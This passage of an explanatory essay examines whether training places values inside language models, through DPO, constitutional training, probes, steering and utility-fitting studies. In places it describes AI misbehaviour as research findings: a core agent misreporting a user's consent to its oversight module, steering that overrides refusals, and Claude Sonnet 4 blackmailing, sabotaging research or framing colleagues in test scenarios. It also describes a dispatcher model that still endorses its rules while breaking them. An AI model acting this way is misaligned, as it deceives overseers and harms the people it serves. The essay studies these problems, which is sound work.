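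Some researchers would still consider the separation an advantage. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* argues that compliance with the most important norms shouldn't depend on what the trained policy chooses, and that the system should make violations impossible. A hospital does this when it locks a medicine cabinet and requires two signatures. The comparison works well for deleting records or transferring money, where software can withhold access, but less well for secrets, because an assistant that knows about the pills and needs to talk to Maria's daughter always has some way of telling her.

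Both descriptions of GRACE seem accurate, since the norms are inside the system but outside its most capable part. The arrangement is only as secure as the information that passes between the core agent and the moral module. If the module relies on the core agent's notes for what Maria said, the core agent can record that she consented even if she didn't. Designers can prevent this by giving the module its own access to the conversation, but the module then needs much of the core agent's ability to understand language. That will probably require a trained neural network, and the norms will then depend on what the network learned in training.

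## Does training put values inside a neural network's decision procedure?

A large language model is a network of billions of numbers, called weights, that turn the text so far into probabilities for what comes next. Training adjusts all the weights together and doesn't produce a separate utility function that an engineer could read. If Maria's assistant runs on such a network, any utility function or permissibility filter it has lies in the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and geography. Researchers therefore have to run experiments to find out whether values are part of the network's decision procedure.

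### What training changes

Preference training starts from pairs of replies to the same request, with a label for which reply is better. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the weights to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y^+$ the better reply and $y^-$ the worse one. $\pi$ is the probability the network now gives a reply, and $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave that reply before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant the developers set.

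Suppose the assistant starts with a 0.2 probability of promising Maria silence and a 0.2 probability of saying it has told her daughter. Training moves these to 0.4 and 0.1. The first probability has doubled and the second has halved, so with $\beta = 1$ the bracket is $\ln 4$ and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.22. The formula contains only the probabilities of replies, so any change to the weights that raises the first and lowers the second reduces the loss, whether it makes the assistant take Maria's confidence into account or gives it a habit of sounding discreet.

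Developers also train networks on written principles, in a document often called a constitution. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes one such procedure in three stages. The network first trains on synthetic documents that describe the constitution's rules in various settings. Another model then answers questions using the constitution, and the network learns to give those answers without seeing the document. Finally, a judge model checks the network's own answers against the constitution, and reinforcement learning rewards the ones that comply.

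*Living constitutions* (2026) compares two versions of the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The 2023 version was a set of short rules drawn from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The current one gives reasons for each of its values and favours good judgment over rigid rules. The training material therefore now includes reasons as well as verdicts, but the network still learns from it by predicting text and earning scores. It can get better at either without the reasons affecting its choices.

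### One training record, two goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gave this worry its usual name, the "inner alignment problem". It considered networks that training has turned into optimisers, which search for actions that do well by some objective of their own. The problem is that this objective may differ from the one the developers trained on. The paper called its work speculative and noted that a learned algorithm that isn't an optimiser might never push an objective to harmful extremes.

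Researchers can now deliberately build training examples that fit two different values. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. The dispatcher could follow a Charter, which gives each run to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year regardless of price, or it could pick the cheapest crew. The team trained one copy of a network on documents about Charter-following dispatchers and another on documents about profit-seeking ones. They then trained both copies on the same 8,192 worked examples, in which the Charter's choice was always also the cheapest crew.

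When the researchers tested the two networks on cases where the motives conflict, the first picked the Charter's crew 90 per cent of the time and the second picked the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. The worked examples fitted both motives equally well, so the difference came from the earlier documents. Turner had made this point with an argument about a goal that happens to be red, and the experiment demonstrates it in a network of about 110 billion weights. However, the experiment's world is artificially simple, and the team ran most conditions only once.

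### Representing a value and acting on it

A network has to represent human values even if those values don't influence what it does. To continue a story in which someone reveals a friend's secret, it must predict that the friend will be hurt. If Maria tells an assistant a secret, the assistant could use the same knowledge to keep the secret, or to work out how to tell her daughter without Maria noticing.

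Researchers often look for such knowledge with a linear probe. They record the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and fit a weighted sum of them to predict, for example, whether a reply reveals something told in confidence. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that later parts of the network use it.

Better evidence comes from changing the representation and leaving everything else alone. If $h$ is the activation at some point and $w$ is the direction that the probe found, a researcher can replace $h$ with

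$$h' = h + c\,\bar{n}\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the typical size of an activation and $c$ sets the strength of the push. This is called steering. Suppose that strengthening "this breaks a confidence" makes the assistant keep quiet, and weakening it makes the assistant tell the daughter. The representation then contributes to the choice. The researcher should also try a random direction of the same size, because any large enough disturbance can change what a network does.

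### A utility function fitted to choices

The best-known attempt to find values in language models started from their choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 models pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to name the one it preferred, with no option to decline. The team asked each question in both orders and fitted a utility function to the answers. It treats each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, it first measures how far apart the two curves are:

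$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The model then picks $x$ with probability $\Phi(d)$, the share of a standard bell curve below $d$. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick $x$ about 84 per cent of the time.

The fit improved as models grew more capable. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Linear probes predicted the utilities from activations, and were more accurate in larger models.

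Some of the fitted values were unpleasant. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues got such rates by fitting a curve $U(N) = a \ln N + b$ for $N$ lives in each country. If two countries have the same $a$, the numbers of lives that count as equal stand in the ratio

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = e^{(b_2-b_1)/a}$$

A ten-to-one rate therefore requires a gap in $b$ of 2.3 if $a$ is 1, but only 0.46 if $a$ is 0.2. A model that hardly responds to the number of lives will show extreme exchange rates even if its preference between countries is slight.

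The team also tried to alter the utilities, an approach they call utility control. They simulated a citizens' assembly with profiles sampled from United States census data, and changed a model's preferences to match the assembly's. They report that this reduced political bias and carried over to new scenarios.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". The results show that the answers are far more consistent than one would expect from a model repeating scattered opinions. But a formalist, who regards a utility function as a convenient summary of preferences, could accept all of these results. The probes show that a network contains information about which outcome it will pick, and rewriting the preferences shows that training can change the answers. Neither finding isolates a ranking that the network uses to choose.

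### Changing the form of the question

A month later, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, used GPT-4o to repeat the comparison of countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model again ranked lives in some countries above lives in others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that answer for every pair, so all 11 countries ranked equally.

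Other changes to the wording also affected models' answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and reversed the order of the options or asked for a number instead of the full answer. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, models compared job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values. Asking a model to explain itself before rating them shifted some ratings substantially.

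This weakens the claim about nationalities considerably. A forced choice can make a consistent way of breaking ties look like a preference. It also can't record the gaps in preferences that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues described. But the neutral answer doesn't prove that GPT-4o values everyone equally. Training may have taught it to say so when asked directly, and it might still favour one nationality when it sorts visa applications. People's survey answers also depend on the form of the question, and this isn't usually taken to mean that people have no values.

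### Do the preferences motivate anything?

A preference that guides behaviour should have effects outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities by the same method, and these predicted new choices with an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays, grant abstracts and translations, and told them that the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. The model had ranked this outcome either near the top or near the bottom. Other models judged the work without knowing about the prize.

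| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Prize the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class writer", against "a skilled writer" | 61.2% |
| Prize that funds something harmful, against no prize | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The other three show that the models can write better or worse, and that the judges can tell the difference. So a model can rank outcomes coherently without being motivated by that ranking, at least in how well it writes an essay.

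The result could also mean that a utility function matters when the model decides what to do, but not when it decides how well to do it. Developers train models to do their best for every user, and we would expect a conscientious translator to work equally hard whichever charity gets the fee. Most of the prizes were also good causes, such as saving the lives of people of one nationality instead of another. The harmful prizes lowered quality, which suggests that some of the model's evaluations do affect how well it writes.

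A model's statements about its values are even weaker evidence. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) asked models to choose between actions with uncertain results. Utilities estimated from those choices described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. *Self-CTRL* (2026) notes that models often break the principles they state, and trains them to be consistent. The training can change a model's explanations, so that it admits it sometimes breaks a principle, or its behaviour, so that it stops breaking it.

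### Steering a choice

The strongest evidence that a network's evaluations contribute to its choices comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues' *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). They repeatedly had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to carry out. They fitted a utility to each task and trained a linear probe to predict it from the model's activations. On Gemma, the predictions for new tasks correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87. The correlation was still 0.83 for tasks on a topic absent from the probe's training data, so the probe had learned more than which topics the model prefers.

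The team then steered Gemma by pushing the activations for one task up along the probe's direction and those for the other down, by at most 6 per cent of their typical size. This gave the model about a 99 per cent chance of choosing the first task, compared with about 1 per cent when the push was reversed. Pushes of the same size in random directions had no effect. The steering worked even when one task was harmful and the other wasn't, and it could also override the model's refusals of harmful requests.

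This meets the test that changing the representation should change the choice. It also fits the realist's picture of a utility function, on which the agent uses some internal quantity when it chooses. But that quantity depended on which character the model was playing. When the researchers told Gemma to play an evil persona, the probe now scored harmful tasks above harmless ones, and steering with the original direction still controlled what the persona chose. The direction seems to represent roughly what the current persona favours. If a visitor persuaded Maria's assistant to play a village gossip, the same mechanism might favour telling her daughter.

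Researchers also learn little about norms from a single direction for overall favour, because it represents considerations that have already been added up. To show that Maria's request works as a reason, they would have to steer the representation of the request itself and find that the request lowers the value of telling when a vitamin is at stake but is outweighed when insulin is at stake.

### How one value spreads to others

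A company that trains one value into a model may unintentionally change others. Ibrahim and colleagues found in 2026 that training models to be warmer made them agree with users more and make more errors. Liu and colleagues, cited earlier on generalisation, measured such side effects systematically.

The researchers took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. For 49 of these, they found enough public data to train models on one value at a time with direct preference optimization (DPO), using 4,000 pairs of replies per value. They also trained models on single values by imitation (supervised fine-tuning), using up to 5,000 synthetic prompts per value. They applied both methods to four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families, ranging from 7 to 32 billion parameters.

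To see what else had changed, they wrote 11,188 short scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Another model judged how well each action served a given value. Let $a$ be the average score for value $v_2$ before training on $v_1$, and $a'$ the score afterwards. The effect of the training is

$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

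Suppose a model scores 0.6 on honesty, and training it to keep confidences raises this score to 0.8. The gain is half of the possible 0.4, so $G$ is 0.5. If the score drops to 0.45 instead, it has fallen by a quarter, and $G$ is −0.25. The values of $G$ for each model and training method form a table of 49 rows and 66 columns.

The aim was to predict this table before any of the training. One method uses persona vectors. For each value, the base model writes replies that support the value and replies that oppose it, and the researchers subtract the average activations of the second group from those of the first:

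$$p_v = \bar{h}_{\text{support}} - \bar{h}_{\text{oppose}}$$

Researchers compute a vector for each value at every layer of the network and choose the layer where adding the vector steers the model's replies most strongly. Two values count as similar if their vectors point in similar directions. A related method uses the direction in which one step of preference training would push the activations.

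The best methods based on activations reached a correlation of 0.45 with the effects of training, compared with 0.05 for the values' written descriptions. Comparing written examples of the values in use did considerably better than comparing descriptions, but not as well as comparing activations. No method of this kind could reach 1, because similarity is symmetric and the effects of training aren't. If training for honesty makes a model more tactful, but training for tact makes it less honest, one similarity score can't match both effects. Liu and colleagues estimated the ceiling at about 0.89. As a rough comparison, squaring the correlations shows that the best methods account for about a fifth of the variation in the rankings, while a method at the ceiling would account for about four fifths.

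The pattern of similarities was much the same across models, with an average correlation of 0.84. This correlation was measured only between models, so it isn't evidence of representational alignment with humans. Similar training text may explain much of it.

Liu and colleagues also trained one Qwen model on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated the values into the conversation as if the model had said it, and checked whether the model returned to its principles. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors were better at returning to their principles (a correlation of 0.43). The similarity of the values' descriptions didn't reliably predict this.

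The study shows that training a model on one value also changes others, and that the base model's activations contain some information about which values will change and by how much. An engineer could use this information to check whether training Maria's assistant to be warmer is likely to make it less discreet, which can't be determined from the dictionary meanings of "warmth" and "discretion".

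It doesn't show that a trained model uses any of these values when it acts. Habits would spread in the same way. If "don't message relatives" and "don't message neighbours" use overlapping activations, training on one will strengthen the other, even if privacy plays no part in the network's decisions. Choosing the layer involves steering, so the persona vectors can affect behaviour. But the main finding is a correlation between similarities before training and behaviour after it. That behaviour consists of choices in short written scenarios, and another model scored those choices.

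### Teaching the reasons

If habits and values can look alike in training, one remedy is to train on the reasons as well. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report Anthropic's experience with this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague for a crime.

| Further training | How often the model misbehaved |
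|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant acts well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Conversations in which it advises a user about the user's own dilemma | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

The advice dataset in the fourth row was much smaller and never showed an AI facing a dilemma of its own, yet training on it helped the model behave well when it faced one. A habit of declining particular acts would be unlikely to transfer that far, so it is more plausible that the model learned something general about what counts for and against an action.

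The company also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment this cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

These are a developer's tests of its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain why the methods work. The "reasoning" in the training data is the explanation a user would see. Replies that contain it may also be more careful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. A control with equally thoughtful replies that give irrelevant reasons would help show whether the reasons themselves matter.

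Chloe Li and colleagues studied a similar method in 2026. They trained models on documents about the principles behind the models' intended behaviour, then showed them examples of that behaviour, and found that the documents shaped what the models learned from the examples. Baines and colleagues confirmed this effect with their dispatchers and then looked for its limits.

They replaced 164 of the 8,192 worked examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the dispatcher breaks the Charter by picking the cheapest crew. The network that had read about the Charter then followed it 13 per cent of the time, down from 90. Before the change, it chose the Charter's crew even when that crew was expensive. Afterwards, it did so less often as the extra expense grew. In the terms used earlier, it now treated breaking the Charter as a penalty to weigh against expense, rather than treating the Charter as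 a norm.

Reading about a rule also didn't reliably lead the network to apply it. The team left two of the Charter's seven clauses out of the worked examples. A network that had never read the Charter acted in line with those two clauses 19 per cent of the time, and one that had read it did so 53 per cent of the time. In another model, the increase was only from 26 to 37 per cent. The gains were smaller still when the documents described the clauses without showing anyone apply them.

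The two papers may be compatible, because Anthropic's later training rewarded conduct that fitted the constitution, while some of the dispatchers' later examples rewarded the opposite. Baines and colleagues also note that companies may have better methods than the public ones used in their paper. Still, real training data probably contains some examples that reward breaking the rules, and 2 per cent is a small share.

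Talking to the dispatcher would not have revealed the change, because after the 164 examples it still knew the clauses and endorsed the Charter about as often as before. In another experiment, a model that reasons in writing before it answers often went through the Charter's requirements, sometimes in phrases it could only have learned from the documents, and then picked the cheapest crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Steering could help distinguish these possibilities by strengthening the network's representation of a clause. If that brought back the Charter's choice, the rule would still be connected to the decision but outweighed by other factors. If nothing changed, the network would be able to describe the rule, but its decisions would not depend on it.
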